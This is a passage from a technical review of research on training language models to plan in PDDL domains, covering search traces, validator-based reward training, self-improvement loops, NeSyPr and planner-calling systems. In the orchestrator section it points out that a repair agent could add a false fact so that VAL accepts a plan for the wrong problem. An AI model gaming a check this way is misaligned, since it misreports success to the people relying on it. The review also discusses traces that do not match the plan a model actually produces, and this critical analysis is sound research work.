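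Valmeekam and colleagues describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct plans and valid traces. This description is too strong for the familiar tree mazes, where only about one in forty correct plans had an invalid trace, but it is more accurate for harder problems. In a smaller experiment with tree mazes, the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 87.9% at familiar trace lengths to 51.8% at the longest, where only 16.2% of plans were correct. Valmeekam and colleagues also found many correct plans with invalid traces in the original Searchformer maze models, which adds to the doubt about whether Searchformer's shortened Sokoban traces are real searches.

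The opposite failure also occurred. Across five kinds of test maze, 8.2% of the tree-maze network's outputs contained a trace with no illegal steps, followed by a plan that did not match the path the trace had found. Checking only the trace would not have revealed the mismatch.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each training maze with its correct plan but a trace from another maze. If traces helped models only because they solve the given maze, these swapped traces should not have helped.

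| Training mazes | Test mazes | Plans only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Tree | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Tree | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | Tree | – | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The caves have open chambers and loops. The swapped models wrote no valid traces for the mazes they were given, yet they did as well as the others or better in nearly every test. The result for random walls held up with different starting weights and with a different shuffle of the traces.

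Some of the swapped models' lead may come from finishing more of their outputs in the required format. Over the five kinds of test maze, about 36% of outputs from the tree-maze network trained on correct traces broke that format, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart. A model that relies on its trace has thousands of chances to make an error before it reaches the plan, while the swapped model only has to write something that looks like a search.

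As the share of swapped training traces grew, accuracy first fell, then rose again as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. Plausibly, a model can learn to rely on a trace or to ignore it, but does worse when it can't tell which to do.

After reinforcement learning on mazes with random walls, the model trained on correct traces increased its share of correct plans from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

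A position paper from the same group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), argues against reading such text as a record of thought. The maze experiments support a narrower claim, that a correct plan doesn't prove the trace before it is sound, and that a model can learn to write convincing search steps whose content contributes nothing to the plan. But the experiments don't show that the models trained on correct traces ignored them.

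### What else a trace could contribute

Swapped traces raised accuracy on tree mazes from 10.0% to 83.3%. They can't have helped by passing on information about the maze, since each trace in training was unrelated to the maze it was paired with. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that reasoning tokens store the state of a computation in a form unrelated to their English meaning. The mismatch between trace and maze also limits how far this idea can explain the result.

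Extra computation is one possible explanation. While the model writes an irrelevant trace, its layers can still process the maze, and later tokens can use the results. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau and Merrill, 2024) showed that transformers can solve two hard algorithmic tasks with meaningless dots in place of reasoning, though the models needed special training to use the dots. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), adding filler after the question also helped large pretrained models. Accuracy rose from 27.3% to 35.6% for Kimi, an open model, on one kind of addition problem, and from 61% to 70% for DeepSeek on a letter puzzle.

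The traces may also teach general facts about mazes, such as which coordinates are next to each other. A trace from the wrong maze contains this information just as a trace from the right one does. This would fit Dualformer's 80.0% without a trace, since the model can still use knowledge stored in its weights when it writes only the plan. Training one model on dots and another on swapped traces of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations, but *Beyond Semantics* doesn't include this comparison.

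A model that already knows about coordinates should then gain little from swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 tree mazes with traces written as English sentences:

| Training | New tree mazes | Mazes with long corridors | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% |

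They consider these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, but on the main question the results are the opposite. Swapped traces were no better than plans alone, while correct traces raised accuracy by 21 points in mazes with long corridors. In the caves, however, plans alone did best. In the first two columns, every correct plan from the model trained on correct traces also had a valid trace.

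*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also found that the content of the traces matters. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, for which a program can check every step. On familiar problems, models trained on swapped traces scored 82%, below the 88% of a model that wrote no trace. On problems longer than any in training, both scored about 17%, roughly what a model would get by always answering zero. Models trained on correct traces still solved 58% to 83% of these, but on the longest problems 31.6% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace.

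The results for mazes and mathematics may differ because a network can more easily do without the written steps in a maze, though neither paper tests this. A chain of twenty calculations, each depending on earlier ones, is hard to fit into a fixed number of layers. Many cells of a maze can be ruled out in parallel, for instance by filling in dead ends from all sides at once.

Editing a trace and letting the model continue tests more directly whether the model uses what it has written. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) did this with four pretrained Qwen3 models answering questions from a set of documents. Replacing the right answer in the trace with a wrong one made 40% to 64% of previously correct answers wrong, while deleting a step did so for only 5% to 16%. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) used a similar method on models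 playing a board game. The models' traces looked like tree search and affected which move they chose, but they mostly chose the same move after passages about positions many moves ahead were removed.

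## Training beyond the reference plan: validator feedback and self-improvement

A planner's plans and search traces show a model what the planner did, but not the mistakes the model itself will make. Alternatively, the model can write its own plans, have them checked by a validator such as VAL, and train on the results. VAL accepts any valid plan, whether or not it matches the planner's.

### Rewarding any valid plan

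In the simplest version, a plan gets a reward R of 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and training minimises

−R · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

This is the fine-tuning loss from the first section multiplied by R, except that the model wrote the plan y itself. Invalid plans contribute nothing to the loss, so the method amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own valid plans. Wang and colleagues prove this for their simplified setting.

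Reward training can beat fine-tuning on a fixed set of plans because the model keeps finding valid plans that were not in the original data. Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random graph of 100 nodes, using about a fifth of the possible start-goal pairs. Further fine-tuning on the original paths lowered its accuracy on new pairs, while reward training starting from the same model raised it.

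The model eventually settled on one path per pair, as their theory predicts, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. A common remedy is a penalty for departing from the starting model. Under this penalty, the probability of each next step ends up proportional to q₀ · exp(v/λ), where q₀ is its probability in the starting model, v is the chance that it leads to a valid path, and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, a step that always leads to a valid path gains only a factor of about 2.7 over one that never does, so a good step that was very rare at the start stays rare.

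Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, in which the model estimates the future reward of each possible step. When the only reward was for whether the whole path was correct, accuracy fell to nearly zero. Q-learning worked well with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for each illegal step, and the model kept several valid paths per start-goal pair. VAL could supply both signals, since it checks every action.

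The larger experiments below instead use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several plans for the same problem, and each plan's score is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes plans with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all the plans get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

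### PDDL-Instruct: checking every step

PDDL-Instruct, the method in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, uses more of VAL's output than the verdict on whether a plan is valid. In the first phase, the model trains on correct and deliberately broken plans, each with an explanation of why every action is allowed or why the plan fails. The broken plans violate a precondition, apply an effect wrongly, change a fact that should have stayed the same, or fail to reach the goal.

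A sample explanation in the paper contains a mistake. Blocks A, B and C are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The explanation correctly rejects a plan that stacks A without first picking it up. It then recommends picking up A, stacking it on B, picking up B, and stacking it on C. This plan fails at the third action because A is on top of B. VAL would reject the plan if given it, but it can't check an explanation written in English.

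In the second phase, the model writes a chain of states and actions, and VAL checks each step. Each round of training has two stages. The first trains on single steps, with a loss that counts the facts in which the model's next state differs from the correct one and adds a penalty for errors that VAL finds. The second trains on whole plans, with the loss

2 · [plan invalid] + 0.5 · (error in predicting VAL's verdict).

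The first term is a fixed penalty, and the second trains the model to judge plans. Taken literally, the formula doesn't explain how this stage teaches the model to write better ones.

The researchers compared yes-or-no feedback with detailed feedback, using up to 15 rounds. These are the shares of valid plans for Llama-3-8B, with 100 test problems per domain:

| Training | Blocksworld | Blocksworld with obfuscated names | Logistics |
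|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| Phase 1 only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Phase 2 only, detailed feedback | 72% | 17% | 45% |
| Both phases, yes-or-no feedback | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both phases, detailed feedback | 94% | 64% | 79% |

Detailed feedback gained 5, 15 and 7 points over yes-or-no feedback. With 100 problems, a 5-point difference could easily be chance, but detailed feedback also did better in all three domains with GPT-4. In the sample prompts, even the yes-or-no feedback includes a VAL log that names the failed action. Detailed feedback adds the missing precondition, such as the hand holding A, and an explanation of each step. So the comparison mostly measures the value of knowing why an action failed.

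The paper doesn't identify the planner that produced its training plans or give the size of its training set or test problems. The sample prompts for both training phases come from Blocksworld, one of the test domains. The scores therefore don't show that the method transfers to unfamiliar domains, although the paper describes the improvement as domain-general.

A later comparison was less favourable to PDDL-Instruct. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on 24,000 problems from eight domains, with reference plans from Fast Downward. Their reproduction of PDDL-Instruct solved 54.4% of 480 test problems, while the same model fine-tuned on plans alone solved 76.3%. On problems with reference plans of more than about 80 actions, the figures were 21.3% and 56.9%, possibly because writing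 out every state makes such answers very long. Blocksworld was an exception, with PDDL-Instruct solving 86.7% and plain fine-tuning 33.3%. The reproduction used only three rounds of feedback and was a baseline for the researchers' own method, so it may not show PDDL-Instruct at its best.

### Ten familiar domains and two new ones

Belcamino and colleagues, at the University of Genoa, used VAL's validation results as a reward. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on Probe's plans from the ten-domain dataset described earlier. The fine-tuned model scored 82.9% on the domains it was trained on and 0% on 500 problems from the two new domains, Rover and Briefcase.

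They then trained three variants. One received new arbitrary names such as `a_0` and `p_3` in each problem, with the share of renamed problems rising gradually during training. The second wrote plans in a shorter format, without step numbers, parentheses or an end marker. The third used the short format and VAL's reward. All figures are percentages of valid plans:

| Domain | Standard | Arbitrary names | Short format | Short format with reward |
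|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Average of the other six | 94.8 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| Average of all ten | 82.9 | 71.4 | 72.2 | 78.1 |

Belcamino and colleagues conclude that the model depends heavily on surface form, but most of each drop comes from a single domain. Excluding Maintenance, renaming lowers the average only from 81.2% to 79.3%. Excluding Blocksworld, the short format lowers it from 82.1% to 79.8%. Blocksworld scores were also unstable, with the standard model scoring 96%, 50% and 90% after its first, second and third passes through the data. Each variant was trained only once, so the short format's 4% on Blocksworld may reflect chance variation in training more than an effect of the format.

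The result with arbitrary names is also much better than the 0% that Huang and colleagues found on obfuscated domains. Unlike their model, which was trained only on ordinary names, this one was trained on arbitrary names. A model can evidently learn to plan in a familiar domain without meaningful names, but this variant also scored 0% on Rover and Briefcase.

For the reward variant, the model wrote three plans per problem and VAL's verdict set the rewards:

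| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Valid plan | 1 |
| Legal actions, but the goal is missed | 0.1 |
| An action breaks a precondition | −0.1 |
| Syntax error or other failure | 0 |

If the three plans earn 1, 0.1 and −0.1, subtracting their average of about 0.33 gives scores of about 0.67, −0.23 and −0.43. Only the valid plan becomes more likely. If all three fail, the model can still learn to prefer legal actions to illegal ones. One flaw is that an unreadable plan gets a higher reward than a readable one that violates a precondition. This probably mattered little, since the model had already learned the format.

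The untrained model succeeded too rarely for reward training to start from it. Belcamino and colleagues instead started from the short-format model after one pass of imitation, when 51.9% of its plans were valid. Half a pass of reward training raised this to 80.1%, more than three passes of imitation achieved in the same format. However, a full pass of reward training took about five times as long as a pass of imitation, so using the reward saved no time overall.

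The two hardest domains gave opposite results. In Satellite, the reward variant scored 34%, twice the score of imitation alone. In Parking, it scored 14%, while models trained for two more passes on Probe's plans reached 56% and 62%. When a model rarely succeeds, more examples from a planner can help it more than validator feedback on its own attempts.

On Rover and Briefcase, the reward made no difference. All the variants usually wrote legal actions but looped or wandered without approaching the goal. The reward had favoured successful plans only in the ten training domains. Applying it to the new domains might not have helped much either, since a model that never succeeded but wrote mostly legal actions would often get 0.1 for every attempt.

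This model had no successes in 500 attempts, so there is little doubt that it failed on those two domains. A larger model trained on many more domains might do better, although Huang and colleagues' Qwen2-7B, trained on eight domains, also scored 0% on new ones before reinforcement learning. Three plans per problem is also a small group. The published settings restrict each choice to the single most likely token, which would make the three plans identical and leave nothing to learn from. That entry is presumably a mistake.

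### Partial credit for failed plans

Other experiments in 2026 used larger models and graded failures more finely. *SafeGen-LLM* and *SLoSa* both train models to reach the goal while obeying safety rules, such as tightening one nut before another. In SafeGen-LLM, reward training raised the success rate from 87% to 95.5% for Qwen3-14B and from 72% to 85.5% for Llama-8B. In SLoSa, it raised the success rates of three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters from 59–67% to 70.5–76%. In both, reward training included problems not used in the imitation stage, so the extra problems may account for some of the gain, as they did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

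The gains can also be very uneven. For Liu, Zhao and colleagues' own model, which reasons backward from the goals, reward training raised the average from 79.0% to 81.7% over eight domains. Blocksworld rose from 43.3% to 75.0%, while the average of the other seven fell slightly.

To give an unfinished plan partial credit, SafeGen-LLM measures progress by the fraction of goals that hold at the end. In the three-block problem, a plan that moves A from B to C and stops achieves one of the two goals and gets half the available credit, while a plan that correctly puts A on the table gets none. FF's heuristic can also favor the wrong move in this way.

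SLoSa avoids this by running a classical planner on what remains of the problem. If the shortest plan from the start has length d₀ and the shortest plan from the state the model reached has length d, progress is

(d₀ − d) / (d₀ + d).

With A on the table, d₀ is 6 and d is 4, so progress is 0.2. With A on C, d₀ and d are both 6, so progress is 0. The rewards are −0.18 and −0.20, which are in the right order but still far below the reward of 1 for a valid plan. Computing this reward requires the planner to solve a new problem optimally for nearly every readable plan that fails. If the planner runs out of time, the plan gets the lowest progress value.

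### Shorter plans from the model's own attempts

Researchers at Amazon used a model's successful attempts to improve on the planner that trained it. Gieselmann, von Huelsen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement for Fast, High-Quality Plan Generation*, first trained a GPT-2-style transformer from scratch for each of four domains. The training plans came from LAMA, which stopped at the first plan it found for each of 100,000 problems. They then repeated the following steps 15 times:

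1. Take 2,000 problems and let the model write 200 plans for each.
2. Discard the invalid plans.
3. Merge the rest into a graph, with a node for each state and an edge for each action taken.
4. Search the graph for the shortest route to the goal.
5. Fine-tune the model on these routes, or on an earlier plan if it was shorter.

The merged graph can contain a better plan than any the model wrote. Suppose two 14-step plans pass through the same state, one after 4 steps and the other after 9. Following the first plan to that state and then the last 5 steps of the second gives a 9-step plan.

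The table gives average plan lengths on 1,000 new problems per domain. For the models, each figure uses the shortest valid plan of ten attempts.

| Domain | LAMA, first plan | Model before the loop | Model after 15 rounds | LAMA, up to 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 79.4 | 69.0 | 41.9 | 44.9 |
| Logistics | 165.3 | 161.9 | 146.1 | 160.9 |
| Labyrinth | 25.8 | 25.0 | 15.5 | 16.3 |
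| Sokoban | 149.1 | 134.3 | 118.8 | 143.4 |

In Labyrinth, the agent can shift whole rows and columns of the grid as well as move. The final models' plans were about 30% shorter than LAMA's first plans on average over the four domains. The averages leave out problems that a model failed to solve, which favours the Sokoban model most because it solved only 94.4%. But on the Sokoban problems that both solved, a version of the model that tried 1,000 plans and searched the resulting graph averaged 115.0 actions, compared with 133.6 for LAMA given 20 minutes.

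Gieselmann and colleagues also ran A* with LM-cut for up to 48 hours per problem to find optimal plans. On the problems that every method solved, the final models found an optimal plan for 80.8% with 1,000 attempts and 72.8% with ten. LAMA, given 20 minutes, found one for 79.3% and did better than the models in Logistics. The models' clearest advantage on these problems is speed, since ten attempts took 0.5 to 4 seconds on average. On problems too large for A*, LAMA's plans fell further behind the models' plans.

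Training took one to three and a half days per domain on 32 A100 GPUs, while 100 parallel GPU workers wrote about 6 million attempted plans for each domain. Each model works in only one domain.

In a separate test, Gieselmann and colleagues trained a model on nearly a million optimal plans from a specialised Blocksworld solver. With ten attempts per problem, it found an optimal plan for 98.7% of problems with 11 to 25 blocks. There are far too many such problems for the model to have memorised the answers, and it can't have simply put every block on the table first, since that usually wastes moves. With 26 to 100 blocks, 39% of its plans were optimal, and they were 1.65% longer than optimal on average across all its plans. This suggests that the model has learned a very good rule of thumb, though not an exact method. Random problems may also be easier than the worst cases that make optimal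 Blocksworld NP-hard.

The self-improvement loop made plans shorter but hardly increased the number of problems solved. With ten attempts, success rose from 96.7% to 98.7% in Labyrinth and stayed the same or fell slightly in the other three domains. If none of the 200 plans for a training problem is valid, the loop skips that problem, so the model learns nothing from it. LAMA had solved every test problem within 20 minutes, so the experiment could not show whether the models can solve problems that LAMA can't.

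### The first valid plan

A validator can replace reference plans once a model sometimes succeeds, but it can't produce the first success. Before training, every plan by SLoSa's 4-billion-parameter model failed, and 98.5% of its outputs were in the wrong format or named actions or objects that didn't exist. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, three attempts per problem produce a valid plan for only about one problem in 330. A better starting point also helped in PDDL-Instruct. In Blocksworld with obfuscated names, the VAL-checked phase alone brought Llama-3-8B to 17%, but running it after the first phase brought the model to 64%.

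Partial credit can help a model with no successes, but rewarding legal actions alone doesn't lead it to the goal, and rewarding the fraction of goals achieved can mislead it. The distance to the goal is a better guide, but computing it takes a planner. Starting with easy problems can also help, because short plans are easier to find by chance. SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa move from easier to harder problems during reward training, though only after imitation training.

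A planner also confirms that a problem has a solution. If a problem has none, VAL will reject every plan the model writes, and the trainer can't tell from the verdicts whether the problem is impossible or the model is too weak to solve it. A trainer who stops using the planner therefore needs a problem generator that produces only solvable problems.

Random walks can supply both the first plans and solvable problems without a planner, since every walk is a valid plan for reaching the state where it ends. Emami and colleagues got better results from walks without repeated states, and models trained on these walks handled larger Blocksworld problems nearly as well as models trained on Fast Downward's plans. None of the experiments in this section used a validator's reward to improve a model trained on random walks.

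## NeSyPr and planner-calling systems: who searches at run time

Most of the experiments so far aimed to produce a model that plans without a search program at run time. That goal makes most sense for a robot that has to act within seconds on a small computer. In *NeSyPr*, Choi, Kim and Woo (2025) trained small language models on Fast Downward's plans for this purpose. Other researchers keep the planner at run time and give the language model a different job, such as writing the PDDL.

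### A codebook of procedures

NeSyPr is short for "neurosymbolic proceduralization". The idea comes from a psychological theory in which people turn facts into automatic skills through practice. In NeSyPr, the skills are stored in a codebook, a list of 256 vectors of 32 numbers each, which the network learns along with the plans. Each layer of the network uses the codebook in four steps:

1. It updates a set of memory slots that summarise the current facts, the goal and the action rules.
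2. It cuts each slot into pieces of 32 numbers.
3. It replaces each piece with the nearest vector in the codebook.
4. It joins the pieces again and adds the result to its own computation.

The network represents every problem with the same 256 vectors, so it can recombine what it learned on one problem when it works on another.

At run time, the weights no longer change, but the robot finds out after each task whether it succeeded. It stores the combinations it used in one bank if it succeeded and in another if it failed. On the next task, the network compares each new combination with both banks and swaps in a stored one if the two are nearly identical. This gives two probabilities for each possible next token, p⁺ based on past successes and p⁻ based on past failures. The network prefers the token with the highest value of

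log p⁺ − log p⁻,

but considers only tokens whose p⁺ is at least a tenth of the highest.

Suppose the robot has to heat an egg. For "fridge", p⁺ is 0.5 and p⁻ is 0.6, so p⁺/p⁻ is about 0.8. For "microwave", p⁺ is 0.4 and p⁻ is 0.1, so the ratio is 4. The robot goes to the microwave because its ratio is higher.

In Minecraft, a PDDL crafting domain, NeSyPr solved 65.2% of test problems. It solved 59.9% without the contrast between successes and failures, and 47.9% without the codebook. The contrast works on codebook combinations, so removing the codebook presumably removes the contrast too. If so, the codebook adds about 12 points and the contrast about 5.

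### Results from 20 to 549 solved problems

The training sets were far smaller than the thousands of plans used to train Plansformer or PlanGPT. The last column gives the best result among the other methods that Choi and colleagues tried with small models.

| Test | Training problems | NeSyPr | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLGym, Minecraft | 29 | 65.2% | 53.3% |
| PDDLGym, Rearrangement | 20 | 73.5% | 58.2% |
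| PDDLGym, GlibRearrangement | 40 | 58.7% | 48.3% |
| VirtualHome, unseen tasks | 77 | 61.1% | 48.7% |
| ALFWorld, unseen tasks | 549 | 59.7% | 49.1% |

PDDLGym packages PDDL problems as small games, and VirtualHome simulates household chores. In ALFWorld, the text version of ALFRED, NeSyPr's model received PDDL facts instead of English descriptions, so its score isn't comparable with Choudhury and Sodhi's. The score also depended on task order, falling to 41.1% when tasks were grouped by environment instead of by type of behaviour.

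NeSyPr solved all its training problems in the three PDDLGym domains, but its scores there fell by 26 to 41 points on new problems. The "unseen" tasks have new goals but the same action rules, so none of these tests shows whether NeSyPr could handle a new domain, where earlier fine-tuned models had failed.

With 1 billion parameters, NeSyPr took 1.2 seconds per plan on average and solved 73.2% of the problems in one comparison. With 8 billion, it took 5.2 seconds and solved 89.0%. On a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, plans took 5.0 seconds on average and 11.4 at most. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, took 209 seconds and solved 26.5%. But Choi and colleagues limited its output to 3,000 tokens, which may have cut off some of its answers.

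### The planner that lacked information

Choi and colleagues also report a 62.1% higher success rate than Fast Downward on unseen tasks with changing conditions. This is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, because the same paragraph gives the difference between 73.2% and 26.5% as 46.7%, and between 89.0% and 53.0% as 36.0%. If so, Fast Downward solved at most 37.9% of these tasks, and probably almost none, since NeSyPr's highest score on unseen tasks elsewhere in the paper is 61.5%.

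Fast Downward failed because its input was incomplete, whereas a trained model can guess where a missing object is likely to be. That is an advantage for a household robot, but it isn't evidence that the model searches better. A fairer comparison would use a planner that also starts from a guess and replans when the guess is wrong. Choi and colleagues don't report one.

With complete information, a classical planner would have a higher success rate than NeSyPr. For the PDDLGym tests, Choi and colleagues kept only problems already verified as solvable, and they note that classical planners can verify most problems in these domains. NeSyPr solved 59% to 74% of the problems they kept.

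The NeSyPr paper also compared speed on tasks that took the planner more than 10 seconds. NeSyPr solved 50.6% of these within 5 seconds, while the planner took up to 22 seconds to reach a similar rate. Choosing tasks that are slow for the planner favours the model. The result also depends on the planner's configuration. The VirtualHome and ALFWorld training plans were optimal, and if the planner also had to find optimal plans in the speed test, a satisficing configuration might have met the limit.

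NeSyPr still receives the action rules, current facts and goal in symbolic form at run time. It therefore replaces only the search, and someone still has to write the formal model.

### Translating the problem for a planner

*LLM+P* (2023) keeps the classical planner and uses the language model to translate. A person supplies the PDDL domain, the model turns an English description into a PDDL problem, the planner solves it, and the system translates the plan back into English. The rationale is that language models plan badly but translate well, and that PDDL can be treated as another language.

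Translation can also go wrong. In an example from *LLM+P*, GPT-4 wrote a Blocksworld problem whose syntax looked correct, but it included a made-up predicate, `empty`, and left out the fact that one block was on the table.

How much such a mistake matters depends on whether the planner can detect it. In the three-block problem from the first section, A starts on B, and the goal is a tower with C on B and A on C. If the model leaves out `(ontable C)`, the hand can never pick C up, and Fast Downward reports that no plan exists. If the model leaves out the goal `(on A C)`, Fast Downward returns this plan:

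```
1. (unstack A B)
2. (put-down A)
3. (pick-up C)
4. (stack C B)
```

The plan is optimal for the problem in the file, and VAL accepts it, but A is still on the table. Neither the planner nor VAL can detect the mistake, because neither takes the English request as input.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* trains models to make fewer translation errors. It fine-tunes them on pairs of English descriptions and PDDL problems, then uses preference training to teach them to favour the correct file over a damaged copy. A validator and Fast Downward select damaged copies that have no solution or lead to a much worse plan. These planner runs all take place before training. The loop in this "planner-in-the-loop" method runs at test time, when the model corrects its file using up to five rounds of error messages from the validator and planner.

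The table shows how often Fast Downward found a plan on a test with 13 domains. The paper defines this rate as covering only files that the planner could read.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

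Fine-tuning produced nearly all the improvement in the first three models, but it made GPT-OSS-20B worse, and feedback only made up for that loss. Larger problems were still difficult. With 40 objects, the planner succeeded about 42% of the time, even with feedback.

Blocksworld was not among the trained Llama model's 13 training domains, but the model's files still led to a plan for 87.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems with misleading names. This is an upper limit on correct answers, since a plan for the wrong goal also counts. The plan-writing model of Huang and colleagues scored 0% on obfuscated domains. Copying facts and goals into a fixed format seems to transfer much better than choosing actions, which makes sense because the translator doesn't have to work out what the actions lead to.

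### Training a model to choose the next repair

If the model has to write the domain as well as the problem, it can fail in many more ways. Recent systems therefore use a set of repair programs, called agents, and an *orchestrator* that decides which one to run next. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system with 21 agents, most of them prompted language models. For example, one removes invented predicates and another adds missing facts to the start state. After each repair, Fast Downward tries to solve the problem and VAL checks the plan. The system stops when VAL accepts a plan or after ten rounds.

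Earlier versions used a large commercial model as the orchestrator. Mangannavar and colleagues replaced it with HALO, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B that reads the current files and error messages and outputs a single token, the number of the next agent. Fixed rules handle about 35% of the decisions, such as calling the syntax agent after a syntax error.

HALO's training data came only from runs that used GPT-5-mini as the orchestrator and ended in a valid plan. This is again imitation learning, but the model learns to imitate the choice of repairs, while Fast Downward chooses the actions. Rewording the requests and renaming objects expanded about 200 successful runs into 12,000 to 15,000 training decisions.

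The system succeeded on 94.9% of PlanBench problems with HALO, 91.6% with GPT-5-mini and 97.8% with Gemini-3-Flash. To test HALO on unfamiliar domains, Mangannavar and colleagues retrained it without four of its eleven domains. Success rates stayed within about 5 points on PlanBench-style domains and 8 points on other classical ones, with the largest drops where names were obfuscated. HALO did far better on new domains than the plan-writing models, but it had less to generalise because general-purpose models edit the PDDL and Fast Downward needs no training for a new domain.

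Mangannavar and colleagues also report that orchestration with HALO cost about 45 times less than with GPT-5-mini. The comparison is uneven because the GPT-5-mini figure includes the repair agents' language-model calls, while HALO's includes only the orchestrator, even though HALO also needs those agents.

A more serious weakness of the success rates is that VAL checks each plan against the PDDL that the system wrote, so a correct plan for the wrong problem counts as a success. The repair loop may encourage such errors because it stops as soon as VAL accepts a plan, even if the agent made the problem solvable by adding a false fact. The prompt tells the agent to add only facts that follow from the request, but VAL can't check whether it does.

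Search time is the other limit. On some long problems, Fast Downward ran out of time whichever repair the orchestrator applied. A timeout also doesn't show whether the PDDL is wrong or just hard to solve.

### Writing the heuristic

A language model can also help with the search while the planner guarantees the result. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave models a PDDL domain and two example problems and asked for a heuristic as Python code. They collected 25 heuristics per domain, ran each on 99 training problems, and kept the one that solved the most. Greedy best-first search then used it on 90 new problems per domain. The model wasn't called during these searches, so its cost didn't grow with the number of problems. With DeepSeek-R1, the 25 heuristics for a domain cost about 77 cents.

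| Heuristic | Planner | Solved, of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| FF | Pyperplan (Python) | 243 |
| FF | Fast Downward (C++) | 295 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Pyperplan (Python) | 373 |

The new heuristics outperformed existing ones even in a slow planner built for teaching. In Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic solved 66 of 90 test problems, while FF's heuristic solved 24 in the same planner. The test problems had up to 488 blocks, and the training problems had at most 29. Both heuristics ran in a plain greedy search, so these results don't compare DeepSeek-R1's heuristic with the full FF system or LAMA.

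The Blocksworld heuristic adds 1 for each misplaced block, plus 2 for every block on top of it. In the three-block problem, this gives 2 when A is on the table, because A and C are both misplaced. When A is on C, it gives at least 3, because C is misplaced and has a block on top. FF's heuristic ranked these two states in the wrong order.

A bad heuristic can slow the search or prevent it from finishing, but it can't make the planner return an invalid plan. FF's heuristic was still better in Floortile, where the planner solved 10 problems with it and 4 with DeepSeek-R1's.

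Later systems extend this approach. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), language models write heuristics in C++ that work in any domain, and one of them extracts a relaxed plan much as FF does. *LeanPlan* (2026) adds proofs of admissibility, so the planner can use model-written heuristics to find optimal plans.

### When to imitate and when to call the planner

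There is little reason to train a language model to imitate a planner if the planner is fast enough and has a correct formal model and complete information. The planner's plans are valid, and it handles new domains and renamed objects without retraining. When plain search is too slow, a heuristic written by a language model is worth trying first because the plans are still guaranteed to be valid.

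If people state their tasks in English but the actions stay the same, as in a warehouse, an expert can write the domain once and a language model can translate each request into PDDL. The main risk is then a wrong goal or start state, which a person may be able to spot by reading a few lines. Letting a model write the domain too is riskier, because a missing precondition affects every later plan.

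Imitation is more attractive when important facts are hidden, provided the model learns from the demonstrations to look for them. It can also help when search is slow for a particular kind of problem and new problems will resemble the training set. PlanGPT's results in Floortile are the best example of this second case.

A middle course is to let the model write a plan, check it with VAL, and call the planner only if the check fails. If the model takes m seconds and succeeds with probability p, and the planner takes t seconds, the average time is

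m + (1 − p)t,

ignoring the very short time VAL needs. This is less than t when m < pt. With NeSyPr's figures for slow problems, 5 seconds and 50.6%, trying the model first saves time if the planner needs more than about 10 seconds. For a 22-second search, the average falls to about 16 seconds. For the model of Attolino and colleagues, which was far slower than its planner, it would only waste time. The calculation assumes that the planner is no slower on the problems the model fails, which may be too optimistic. Running both at once avoids the wait if the computer can handle it.

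When a plan fails the check, the planner can sometimes repair it instead of starting over. One of Mangannavar and colleagues' agents calls Fast Downward to fill the gap between two valid parts of a plan, much as LPG repaired PlanGPT's plans. All of these methods can save time, but they need the same formal model as a planner, so they don't help when nobody has written the PDDL.

The more harm a bad plan can do, the more checking the robot should wait for. If the robot can undo its actions, as in Blocksworld, it can start on an unchecked plan and lose only a few moves when the plan fails. If one action can waste the last of the fuel, the robot should wait until VAL has checked the whole plan. Checking each action just before the robot takes it, as Teriyaki does, would not prevent the waste, because the action that wastes the fuel may be legal.

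## Frontier models tested against classical planners

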